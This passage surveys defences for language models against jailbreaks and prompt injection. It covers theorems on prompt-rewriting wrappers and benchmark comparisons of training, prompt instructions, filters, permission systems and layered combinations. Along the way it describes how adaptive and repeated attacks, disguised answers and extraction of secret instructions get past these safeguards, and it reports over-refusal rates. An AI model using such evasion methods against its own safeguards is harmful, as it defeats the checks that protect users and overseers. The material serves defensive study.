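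Images plausibly meet this requirement, since nearly all possible arrangements of pixels look like noise. But each class also needs a small region of its own. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class rarely comes within 2ε of the regions that hold the other classes. This condition is close to the separation that Yang and colleagues measured, but it allows some exceptions. Pal and colleagues point out that their result doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility theorems, which rule out robust classifiers only when the data are spread out evenly enough.

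Two studies have tried to measure how much of the problem the geometry of real images can explain. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched CIFAR-10 for a region that contained at least a given share of the images but that attackers could reach from as few others as possible. They covered the dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside them as errors. Attackers could change each image by an ℓ∞ distance of at most 8/255.

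| | Errors without an attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Region with few errors | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| Region with more errors | 14.2% | 29.2% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 12.7% | 53.0% |

If geometry fully explained the vulnerability of CIFAR-10 classifiers, every region of about 13% would have to grow to about 53%, as the trained classifier's errors do. Prescott and colleagues later repeated the search with half-spaces and found a region that would leave robust accuracy above 93%, compared with about 82% in the earlier study. This is strong evidence that geometry is not the main cause.

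Both studies searched for a region in which errors would do little harm, without having to label the images outside it. To reach 93% robust accuracy, a real classifier would have to confine its errors to that region and label every other image correctly. The result is not evidence that anyone can build such a classifier.

### Wrappers that rewrite prompts

A different kind of proof makes assumptions about the defence and very few about the data. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study wrapper defences for language models. A function f gives every prompt a score for how unsafe the model's response would be. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ and unsafe if its score is above τ. The wrapper is a function D that turns each prompt into another prompt, and Bhatt and colleagues prove that it can't have all of these properties at once:

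- **Continuity:** similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation:** D(x) = x for every safe prompt x.
- **Completeness:** f(D(x)) is below τ for every prompt x, so that every output is strictly safe.

The theorem assumes that f is also continuous, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece. The main step is called boundary fixation. If there is a continuous path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one, the proof goes as follows:

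1. The score is below τ at the start of the path and above τ at the end. Let z be the first point at which it reaches τ.
2. Every point on the path before z is safe, so the wrapper leaves it unchanged.
3. These unchanged points come as close to z as we like. Because D is continuous, it must leave z unchanged too.
4. The score of D(z) is therefore exactly τ, and the wrapper is not complete.

Bhatt and colleagues give a more general proof that covers connected spaces without such paths. They checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The mathematics is correct, so the only doubt is how much the result matters.

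A one-dimensional example shows how small the failure can be. Let every prompt be a number, with f(x) = x and τ = 0, and let D(x) = min(x, 0). This wrapper is continuous, leaves negative numbers unchanged and turns every positive number into 0, so a prompt's score can fall from 1,000 to 0. The wrapper fails only because 0 is exactly on the threshold and completeness requires a score below it. A wrapper that does nothing is also incomplete, but it leaves the score at 1,000. The theorem puts both wrappers in the same category, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

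We can remove even this failure by using D(x) = min(x, −0.01), which makes every output strictly safe. But it also changes prompts between −0.01 and 0, which were already safe, by up to 0.01. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* reports a more serious version of this problem in real models, where defences against prompt injection make the models worse at handling harmless text that looks like instructions.

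Bhatt and colleagues are right only in a weak sense that their result survives when the wrapper may change the scores of safe prompts by up to some amount. Under the relaxed theorem, some prompt at the threshold keeps a score of at least τ minus the permitted change. This limits the wrapper's safety margin but doesn't force it to let anything unsafe through. The example reaches the limit exactly, with a score of −0.01, and is still completely safe. The original result does hold if the wrapper leaves the scores of safe prompts unchanged, even if it rewords them.

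Capping the score doesn't work for every arrangement of prompts. Suppose the prompts form a disc, with the unsafe ones in the middle and the safe ones in a ring around them. By a standard theorem of topology, no continuous wrapper can leave the ring unchanged and move the whole middle into it, just as nobody can push a drumskin onto its rim without tearing it. Some prompts would stay strictly unsafe, even if the wrapper could slightly alter the safe ones. Whether the trilemma is a technicality therefore depends partly on the shape of the unsafe region, which nobody knows for a real model.

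### When unsafe prompts must stay unsafe

Bhatt and colleagues also prove a stronger result in which a whole region of prompts stays above the threshold. It uses two numbers that describe the wrapper. K is the largest factor by which the wrapper can stretch the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is the largest reduction or increase in the score per unit of distance that the wrapper moves a prompt. Let z be a threshold prompt that the wrapper leaves unchanged. The theorem is that a prompt x stays unsafe whenever

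f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1) × (distance from x to z)

This follows because D(x) is at most K times as far from z as x is, so the wrapper moves x by at most K + 1 times the distance from x to z. Each unit of movement lowers the score by at most ℓ, so the total drop is too small to bring the score down to the threshold.

Such prompts exist near z if the score rises from z in some direction at a rate G greater than ℓ(K + 1). Suppose a prompt has two coordinates, the score is ten times the first plus the second, and the wrapper can change only the second. Then ℓ = 1 and G is about 10. If K = 2, the wrapper can lower a score by at most 3 times the prompt's distance from z. A prompt 0.1 away in the steepest direction scores about 1 above the threshold, and the wrapper can lower that score by at most 0.3, so it stays above the threshold.

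The wrapper in this example fails because it moves prompts in the wrong direction, along the second coordinate only. If it could also change the first coordinate, it could lower the score as fast as the score rises. In that case ℓ equals the steepest slope anywhere, and no prompt can satisfy the inequality. A wrapper limited to the second coordinate could also escape the theorem by stretching distances more, with K above about 9. The result is therefore a useful warning about wrappers that stretch distances little and move prompts in the wrong direction, but it doesn't prove that every continuous wrapper leaves a whole region of unsafe prompts.

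Bhatt and colleagues tested the theorem on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. They arranged prompts on a grid by how indirectly each one asked for unsafe content and how strongly it appealed to authority. Of the 82 grid cells with results, 66 were unsafe. The first wrapper did nothing, so the theorem's prediction that all 66 would stay unsafe was true by definition. The second wrapper moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that would have lowered their scores fastest. The theorem correctly predicted that 3 cells would stay unsafe, but 65 others were also unsafe afterwards. This wrapper also moved the cells that were already safe, although the theorem assumes that it leaves them unchanged. Neither test is strong evidence that the theorem explains how real defences fail.

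A third set of wrappers is more informative. These could jump from one grid cell to another, so they were not continuous:

| Longest permitted jump, in grid steps | Cells still unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 66 |
| 1 | 55 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 |

A wrapper that didn't have to be continuous could make every tested cell safe. The grid was 25 steps wide, so a jump of 8 steps could turn a prompt into a very different request. That may be acceptable when the original request was harmful.

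### Real prompts and the defences outside the theorem

Prompts are strings of characters, with nothing halfway between one string and the next. If we treat them as separate points, the space is not connected and every wrapper counts as continuous, so the trilemma does not apply. Bhatt and colleagues give an example with two prompts, one safe and one unsafe. The wrapper replaces the unsafe prompt with the safe one and has all three properties.

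They respond that any finite set of scores can be extended to a continuous function on a connected space. This is true, but the threshold point z may fall in a gap between real prompts. If one prompt scores −1 and its nearest neighbour scores 1, the extended function must pass through 0 between them, at a point that no user can type. The wrapper would also have to be continuous across the gap, and software that rewrites text need not be continuous.

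Their discrete theorem avoids this problem because it applies to any finite set of prompts. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every output safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. Suppose the wrapper turns an unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt s. It also leaves s unchanged, so both u and s come out as s. A wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged and never merges two prompts therefore can't make any unsafe prompt safe.

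This restriction applies to real systems, but it is mild. If a wrapper replaces a request for a poison recipe with a request for a soup recipe, the model receives the same input as it would if the user had asked for soup. That is usually the purpose of the defence. Anyone who wants to record or investigate attacks therefore has to do so before the wrapper runs.

Randomising the rewrite does not avoid the original trilemma if the average score after rewriting is continuous and equals the original score for safe prompts. Then some threshold prompt has an average score of exactly τ, so its rewrites either all score τ or sometimes score above it. A wrapper whose chance of rejecting a prompt jumps can avoid the trilemma, because its average score need not be continuous.

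Bhatt and colleagues exclude many other defences from the theorem too. Output filters check the model's response, so they don't rewrite the prompt. A system that rejects or redirects some prompts doesn't have to find a safe rewrite for each one. Human review and combinations of several defences are also excluded. Retraining changes f and may leave no unsafe prompts for a wrapper to handle. In their data, GPT-5 Mini never scored above 0.5, so the theorem did not apply to it at a threshold of 0.5.

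The introduction to *The Defense Trilemma* nevertheless cites classifiers that flag suspicious prompts as an example of the defences it concerns. The paper excludes from its theorem any defence that is discontinuous or can refuse, and a classifier that gives a yes-or-no answer and blocks whatever it flags has both properties.

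## How defences for language models compare

Bhatt and colleagues' trilemma leaves out many defences, and no theorem ranks them. Comparing them therefore means measuring how often attacks succeed against each defence and how much it reduces usefulness and adds to over-refusal, delay and computation.

### Training the model

Trained refusal needs no component outside the model, so it adds no delay. Its usual drawback is over-refusal, where a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones that resemble them.

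Anthropic's evaluations of its 2026 models include two examples of this trade-off and one exception. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in the coding tool Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. It also found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The exception was Opus 5, which, according to Anthropic, responded safely to a high share of harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

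Training can also protect a model against prompt injection. SecAlign, for example, trains a model to prefer answers that follow the user's request over answers that follow a planted instruction. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* tested SecAlign and three similar defences. They reduced how often models obeyed planted instructions by 24 to 50 percentage points on average, but all four also made the models more likely to ignore legitimate text. When asked to translate an e-mail that ends "please reply by Friday", such a model might leave out the last line.

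That side effect differs a lot between defences that look equally secure. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, SecAlign reduced obedience to planted instructions to 1.2% and DefensiveTokens reduced it to 3.0%. Among the cases in which the undefended model had obeyed, the model handled the text correctly 54% of the time with SecAlign and 27% of the time with DefensiveTokens. With DefensiveTokens, it ignored the text in 60% of these cases.

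Two trained defences can also trade security against usefulness. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares its own method with Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign. The test was AgentDojo, in which an AI agent carries out office and banking tasks while some of the material it reads contains planted instructions. These are the results for the banking tasks:

| Defence on Llama 3.1 8B | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
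|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 27.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-reflection | 36.1% | 5.6% |

The paper ranks its own method first by adding the share of tasks completed to the share of attacks that failed. This treats a successful attack and an unfinished task as equally bad. If a successful attack is more than about 2.7 times as bad, Meta-SecAlign scores higher than the paper's method. That weighting seems more sensible for an agent that can send money.

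*SecPO* (2026) trained the same Llama model on injections designed to beat it, and reports that the resulting model was much more secure against adaptive attacks than Meta-SecAlign, yet about as useful.

Trained defences are weakest against attackers who adapt or keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for repeated prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, nearly every attacker would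 have succeeded within 40 attempts, so some test scenarios must be much harder to attack than others.

### Instructions in the prompt

A developer can instead write the defence into the prompt, for example by telling the model never to reveal certain information. Two common methods against prompt injection are spotlighting, which marks outside text with special characters, and sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text. These methods add little text to each request.

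A defence's effect depends heavily on the model. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* tested 11 defences on six open models, using plainly worded unsafe requests rather than jailbreaks. PriorityGoal, an instruction to put safety before helpfulness, reduced the share of unsafe requests that a DeepSeek model answered from 18.1% to 7.5%, but on Llama it raised the share from 7.5% to 25.6%. It also cut Llama's score on school-level maths problems from 81% to 8%. A developer who had tested the instruction only on DeepSeek could therefore have missed both problems on Llama.

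Instructions written for a particular model can work well with ordinary users. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and largely fixed this by changing the instructions it gives the models on claude.ai.

These defences do much worse against a persistent attacker. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secret codes into a model's instructions and had a second model try to extract them. The attacking model made ten attempts per round and used the responses to improve the next ten. The paper calls this prompt injection, although the attacker is the user.

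Across more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, every defence that relied on the model to protect the codes eventually failed. Rules against revealing them lasted 49 rounds, and tags around the user's text lasted 84. Telling the model that its developer's instructions outranked the user's lasted 247 rounds, and placing the rules at both the start and the end of the prompt lasted 277.

A short test would have missed most of this. In the first 25 rounds, only 0.4% of attacks on the last of these defences caused any leak, and the worst leak was a fragment of the instructions. Deep and colleagues estimate that tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds can greatly overstate how well a defence works.

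### Input filters

Some input filters use perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) notes that perplexity filtering works against attacks that add a string of gibberish to a request, but not against attacks in fluent language.

Other filters use a model to judge the request. Deep and colleagues combined a list of forbidden patterns with a language model that screened for attacks. This was the first of their defences to fail, after 39 rounds. They attribute the failure to the practically unlimited number of ways to phrase an attack.

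*When LLM Defenses Backfire* describes the drawbacks of such defences in detail. The table covers Mistral 7B, another small open model. Self-Defend has the model examine the request before answering. Retokenization splits words into unusual pieces, and SmoothLLM runs the model on several slightly altered copies of the request. LlamaGuard, an output filter, is included for comparison.

| Defence | Unsafe requests answered | Everyday harmless requests fully refused | Maths problems solved |
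|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 2.0% | 55% |
| Perplexity filter | 27.5% | 43.3% | 55% |
| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 67.7% | 1% |
| Retokenization | 25.5% | 29.0% | 32% |
| SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 3.5% | 44% |
| LlamaGuard | 25.5% | 2.0% | 55% |

Self-Defend stopped nearly all the unsafe requests, but it also refused two thirds of the harmless ones. The perplexity filter hardly reduced unsafe answers, which is unsurprising because the unsafe requests contained no gibberish. More surprisingly, it fully refused about 43% to 45% of everyday harmless requests on all six models, compared with 1.6% to 2.8% without a defence.

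The paper nevertheless recommends perplexity filtering as often the "safest default" for general-purpose assistants, because it preserves accuracy on exam questions and adds very little computation. That is poor advice for an assistant that would then turn away more than two in five harmless users. Exam questions probably pass the filter because they are in fluent, conventional English, unlike many of the messages people type.

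In the table, LlamaGuard does at least as well as the perplexity filter, retokenization and SmoothLLM in every column, so it dominates all three. But it lowered Mistral's accuracy on law questions from 24% to 9%, lower than with any of the other three. If we add law questions as a fourth column, LlamaGuard no longer dominates any of them. Computation also matters, because LlamaGuard greatly increases the amount of text a model has to read, and SmoothLLM increased delay and energy use on Llama by more than 400%.

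### Output filters

In Deep and colleagues' test, the output filter blocked any response that contained text from the model's instructions. Nothing leaked in the extended tests, either with the filter alone or with all the defences combined. The paper reports 15,000 attacks in total, but it also describes six runs of 5,000 each, which would make 30,000.

The result is impressive, but the task was unusually easy to filter. The developer knew the three secret codes in advance, so the filter could search for them. Nobody can make a similar list of every harmful piece of medical or chemical advice. The scoring also used the same kind of exact text matching as the filter, so if the model had written a code backwards or in Base64, both would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Several of them work for a company that sells security testing for AI systems.

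To filter harmful advice, developers need a classifier that can judge meaning. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which used one classifier for requests and another for answers. The system was meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

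Attackers learned to disguise an answer to look harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built classifiers that read the request and the answer together. They paid people to look for jailbreaks that worked on most of eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

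| System | Computation, relative to the older design | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

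The probe in the last row adds almost no computation because it is a simple calculation on internal values the protected model already produces. It sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the larger classifier. Anthropic puts the extra computation for the whole system at about 1%, down from 23.7% in the first version.

The third system dominates the first two because it has lower figures in every column. The fourth does not dominate the third, because it refuses more traffic. The fourth system's saving in computation is much clearer than its advantage in stopping jailbreaks, which is uncertain. Testers found only one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on it, but at the third system's rate, they would have found one or none in that many attempts almost half the time.

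These classifiers can also make an attack less useful when it succeeds. Cunningham and colleagues took two disguises that could get past the older system and tried them on a set of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one disguise and 49% with the other. They warn that attackers could probably find disguises that do less damage to the answers.

A model's safeguards can have a low average refusal rate but a high rate in particular subjects. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed some queries to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. Outside testers reported higher rates, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis saw the switch on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science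 questions, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced switches on biology queries by about 85%.

### Permission systems

A permission system checks an agent's actions from outside the model, so it can block an action even after the model has followed a planted instruction. It does not stop jailbreaks that only produce harmful text.

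*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* tested one such system, Progent, which checks every action against a set of rules. A language model writes the rules for each task and can update them as the agent works. The test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a sample of AgentDojo tasks, with three runs of each condition. The adaptive attack tried to get the rule-writing model to permit a malicious action by presenting it as a harmless, already authorised step.

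| Task set | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent, standard attack | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under standard attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9%, 31.9% |
| Slack (workplace messages) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5%, 20.8% |
| Workspace (e-mail and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3%, 28.5% |
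| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2%, 27.1% |

Progent reduced successful attacks to about a sixth without lowering task completion on the banking tasks, but it roughly halved the number of completed tasks on the other two sets. It also needed roughly 15 times as many model calls per task. The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one on average, probably because the polite disguise also made the agent less likely to follow the planted instructions. The 2.6% is therefore weak evidence that Progent can resist a skilled attacker. The workspace tasks give no evidence on security, since the undefended agent ignored every planted instruction there.

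CaMeL, another permission system, turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside material, and tracks where each piece of data came from. No attack within its threat model succeeded, but its developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

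Permission systems also do not prevent some harms. A planted instruction could make the agent write a misleading summary, and no rule about actions would catch it. Some legitimate tasks require the agent to act on outside text, such as adding an event to a calendar when an e-mail proposes a meeting. CaMeL and some similar systems ask the user to approve such actions, but people who see many requests may start accepting them without reading them.

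How much a defence reduces usefulness depends partly on how well its rules fit the work. *LivePI* (2026) tested a two-layer defence on an agent with access to e-mail, private files and cryptocurrency wallets, adding seven rules for the sensitive resources in that environment. It reports much better security with little loss of performance on 123 ordinary tasks. But somebody has to write such rules for each new environment, and we can't tell from this result how a less careful set would perform.

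### Several families on the same tasks

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the models, tasks and attacks differ. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, avoided much of this problem by running ten defences on the same 60 tasks, with 560 combinations of task and attack. They argue that AgentDojo makes many defences look better than they are, because an agent can plan most AgentDojo tasks in advance and safely ignore every instruction it finds along the way. In AgentDyn's tasks, the agent has to revise its plans and follow some helpful outside instructions, such as a checkout page notice to log in first.

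These are the results for nine of the defences on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model:

| Defence | Family | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Sandwiching | Prompt | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | Input filter | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Input filter | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
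| ProtectAI | Input filter | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | Permissions | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Permissions | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Permissions | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Permissions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

DRIFT, which plans in advance but can revise its limits during the task, dominates PIGuard, ProtectAI, Tool Filter and Progent. Sandwiching dominates having no defence. The other defences trade off against each other, but being undominated doesn't always show that a defence is good. CaMeL is undominated only because no attack succeeded against it, and no attack would have succeeded against an agent that did nothing either.

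How the defences compare also depends on the model. On Claude Sonnet 3.5, no attack succeeded against Progent, while 3.1% succeeded against DRIFT, so DRIFT no longer dominated Progent. With spotlighting, only 3.8% of attacks succeeded, and the model completed 57% of tasks under attack, compared with 34% with DRIFT. However, Li and colleagues used one standard attack, and Nasr and colleagues beat spotlighting more than 95% of the time with adaptive attacks.

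The tenth defence, Meta-SecAlign, is a separate version of Llama 3.3 70B, so it cannot run on GPT-4o. It completed 55% of tasks when there was no attack and allowed 9% of attacks, which Li and colleagues consider the best balance of any defence they tested. They report that the original Llama model completed 10% of tasks, which would mean security training made it far more capable. *Heads of Security* (2026) found a much smaller gain on the same benchmark, from 33.7% to 41.7%. How researchers set up the agent can therefore matter more than which defence they choose.

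*Heads of Security* also tested its own new training method. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the method matched or beat SecAlign on four benchmarks. On Llama 3.3 70B, it reduced the share of AgentDyn tasks completed to 18.3%.

*AutoDojo* (2026) repeated part of the comparison with attacks that a program generated for each defence. On GPT-4o-mini, these raised the attack success rate from 6.6% to 14.8% against PIGuard and from 3.6% to 7.7% against DRIFT, but had little effect on Progent. Most defences that had stopped the standard attack lost much of their usefulness. The exception was ROPE, which kept most of its usefulness and resisted the generated attacks well. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences against prompt injection on 13 benchmarks and found none that was both useful and resistant to adaptive attacks.

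The table below summarises how the families differ. Individual defences within a family can be much better or worse than the entry suggests.

| Family | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection | Cost to harmless use | Delay and computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Stops many harmful requests, but persistent attackers can get through | Strong against standard attacks, weak against adaptive ones | Some over-refusal; may ignore legitimate text | None once trained |
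| Prompt instructions | Varies greatly between models | Modest reduction; adaptive attacks get through | Small on some models, severe on others | Very small |
| Input filters | Each catches only some kinds of attack | Some stop most standard attacks | Often severe | Very small for perplexity, large for repeated runs |
| Output filters | Strong for known secrets and well-defined subjects | Can stop leaks but not other actions | Low on average, high in sensitive subjects | About 1% to 24% for Anthropic's classifiers |
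| Permission systems | None against harmful text | Stops most forbidden actions, but not misleading text | From slight to total, depending on the task | Up to about 15 times as many model calls |

No family of defences dominates another across both kinds of attack, mainly because permission systems don't prevent harmful text and output filters do little to prevent harmful actions. However, an individual defence often dominates another that does the same job.

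### A law or the present state of engineering

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) hypothesises that any attempt to minimise the remaining risk will necessarily make the system less useful or less convenient. The paper supports this with tests of existing filters rather than a proof.

The hypothesis is true of a single classifier with an adjustable threshold. If the classifier gives each request a danger score and blocks everything above 0.8, lowering the threshold to 0.6 cannot reduce the number of harmless requests it blocks. But developers can replace the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues' third system had fewer serious jailbreaks than the older design, refused half as much traffic and used less than a third of the computation. The comparison of jailbreaks is imperfect because the testers' questions and rewards changed between the two systems, but the reductions in refusals and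 computation do not depend on the testers.

The hypothesis becomes true by definition if its defenders apply it only after developers have made every improvement that has no downside, because any further reduction in risk would then have one. This version doesn't show how close today's systems are to the limit, and the rapid progress in classifiers suggests that many of them are far from it.

However, one part of the trade-off is permanent. Suppose 1,000 people send exactly the same question about a dangerous chemical, 990 for good reasons and 10 to hurt somebody. A filter that sees only the text cannot tell them apart. If it refuses everyone, it stops the 10 and turns away the 990. If it refuses half at random, it stops about 5 and turns away about 495. A better classifier cannot improve on this ratio using the text alone.

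Permission systems face the same limit when a planted instruction is identical to a legitimate one, but knowing where the instruction came from can help. Li and colleagues point out that an instruction in a website's own interface deserves more trust than the same words in a customer review. A system that records the source of text can treat the two differently, unless the attacker can write to the trusted source.

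Defenders can overcome the limits of judging a request by its text alone if they check who is asking. Anthropic did this in June 2026 when it released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, so these users can get answers that Fable 5 would withhold from the public. An attacker who steals one of their accounts can get the same answers.

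## Combining defences

If defenders cared only about stopping attacks, a combination would often be the best defence even when none of its parts was. Suppose that two filters check each request to a language model, and the system blocks the request if either filter flags it. The pair stops every attack that either filter would stop alone, so it stops more attacks than either one as long as each catches something the other misses. But by that measure, adding more filters also helps, and the safest system blocks every request. Whether a combination is best therefore depends on how many extra attacks each defence stops and what drawbacks it adds, such as blocking harmless requests. It also depends on whether the defences interfere with each other, which can happen when both change the same model or input.

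### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the second filter also misses 10% of the attacks that get past the first, so the pair misses 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But the pair could miss 8% if the filters mostly fail on the same attacks. We can tell from the individual rates only that the pair misses between 0% and 10%.

An attacker who picks attacks at random needs about 10 tries for a 65% chance of beating one filter, and about 100 tries for a similar chance of beating two independent filters at once. An attacker who knows both filters can search directly for attacks that beat both, and may need far fewer tries.

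Mistakes on harmless requests add up too. If three filters each reject 2% of harmless requests independently, together they reject 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If they all reject the same 2%, the total stays at 2%. Defenders therefore want filters that miss different attacks but wrongly reject the same harmless requests. Even then, a system that blocks whatever any filter flags rejects at least as many harmless requests as its strictest filter, so it seldom does at least as well as every individual filter on both attacks and harmless requests.

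A different rule can avoid this problem. The table assumes three independent filters with the same error rates as before.

| Rule | Attacks missed | Harmless requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Use one filter | 10% | 2% |
| Block if any of the three flags the request | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Block if at least two flag it | 2.8% | 0.1% |

Requiring flags from two of three filters beats a single filter on both measures, though it takes three times as much computation. The improvement disappears if all three filters always make the same mistakes.

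### Layers against jailbreaks

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, from September 2026, tested 15 defences both alone and in combination, which allows a rough check on whether defences fail independently. Its results are averages over five attack methods and two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. PromptGuard, a small filter, let through 46.0% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and WildGuard, a larger one, let through 20.1%. If they failed independently, the pair would let through about 9.2%, but it let through 13.3%.

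| Filters | Reduction, each alone | Reduction together if independent | Measured reduction together |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, WildGuard (requests) | 54.0%, 79.9% | 90.8% | 86.7% |
| Perplexity, PromptGuard (requests) | 19.2%, 54.0% | 62.8% | 69.6% |
| LlamaGuard, WildGuard (answers) | 67.0%, 70.8% | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| LlamaGuard, WildGuard, GuardReasoner (answers) | 67.0%, 70.8%, 67.2% | 96.8% | 86.7% |

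Together, the three answer filters let through about four times as many attacks as they would if their failures were independent. All three are language models that judge whether a conversation is harmful, so they may well miss the same attacks. The perplexity filter and PromptGuard did better together than independence would predict, which suggests that they catch different attacks. These comparisons are approximate because they multiply each filter's average over several attacks instead of multiplying the results for each attack.

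Adding PromptGuard to WildGuard did not further reduce the quality of answers to ordinary questions, which fell by 9.6% both with WildGuard alone and with the pair. It also added only 86 million parameters to WildGuard's 7 billion. But PromptGuard alone reduced quality by just 0.8%, so the pair does not beat it on every measure.

For defences that modify the prompt, the order matters too. The same two modifications reduced attack success by 30.5% in one order and by 21.9% in the other. The more effective order also reduced answer quality more, by 13.9% compared with 9.7%.

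The study picked good configurations at each stage (checking requests, modifying prompts and checking answers) and then combined them across stages. It recommends three systems:

| System | Reduction in attack success | Loss of answer quality | Parameters in the defences | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two request filters, one prompt modification, three answer filters | 97.4% | 9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 seconds |
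| Two request filters, two answer filters | 94.6% | 7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 seconds |
| PromptGuard and WildGuard only | 86.7% | 9.6% | 7.1 billion | none |

None of the three outperforms another on every measure. On two newer models, the larger systems also refused 7% to 8% of harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones, while the smallest refused 1.2% and the undefended models refused none.

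Choosing stage by stage saves a lot of testing, but it finds the best overall system only if the stages don't affect each other. The paper acknowledges that two weak configurations might work better together than two strong ones. Its attacks were chosen by how well they worked on undefended models, so an attacker who targeted the recommended systems would probably do better than these figures suggest.

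### What an output check adds

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tested a layered defence against fixed prompts and against an attacker who had ten attempts. The input layer applies spotlighting to the user's message, then adds a self-reminder of the model's safety obligations. In the output layer, the same model rereads its answer in a fresh context and, if the answer looks harmful, replaces it with a refusal. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates.

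| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, ten attempts | Harmless requests refused, Qwen and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 47.7% | 9.6%, 8.0% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 16.3% | 10.8%, 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 31.3% | 12.4%, 13.6% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% | 11.7% | 19.6%, 25.6% |

With fixed prompts on Qwen, the input layer alone had an attack success rate of 18.3%, so adding the self-reminder to spotlighting lowered the rate by only 2 points. The rate would have fallen to about 14% if the self-reminder had stopped the same share of attacks as it did when used alone. Adding the output check lowered the rate by 8.6 points, which was most of the improvement over spotlighting. The input layer had a larger effect than the output check, lowering the rate by 15.7 points compared with no defence.

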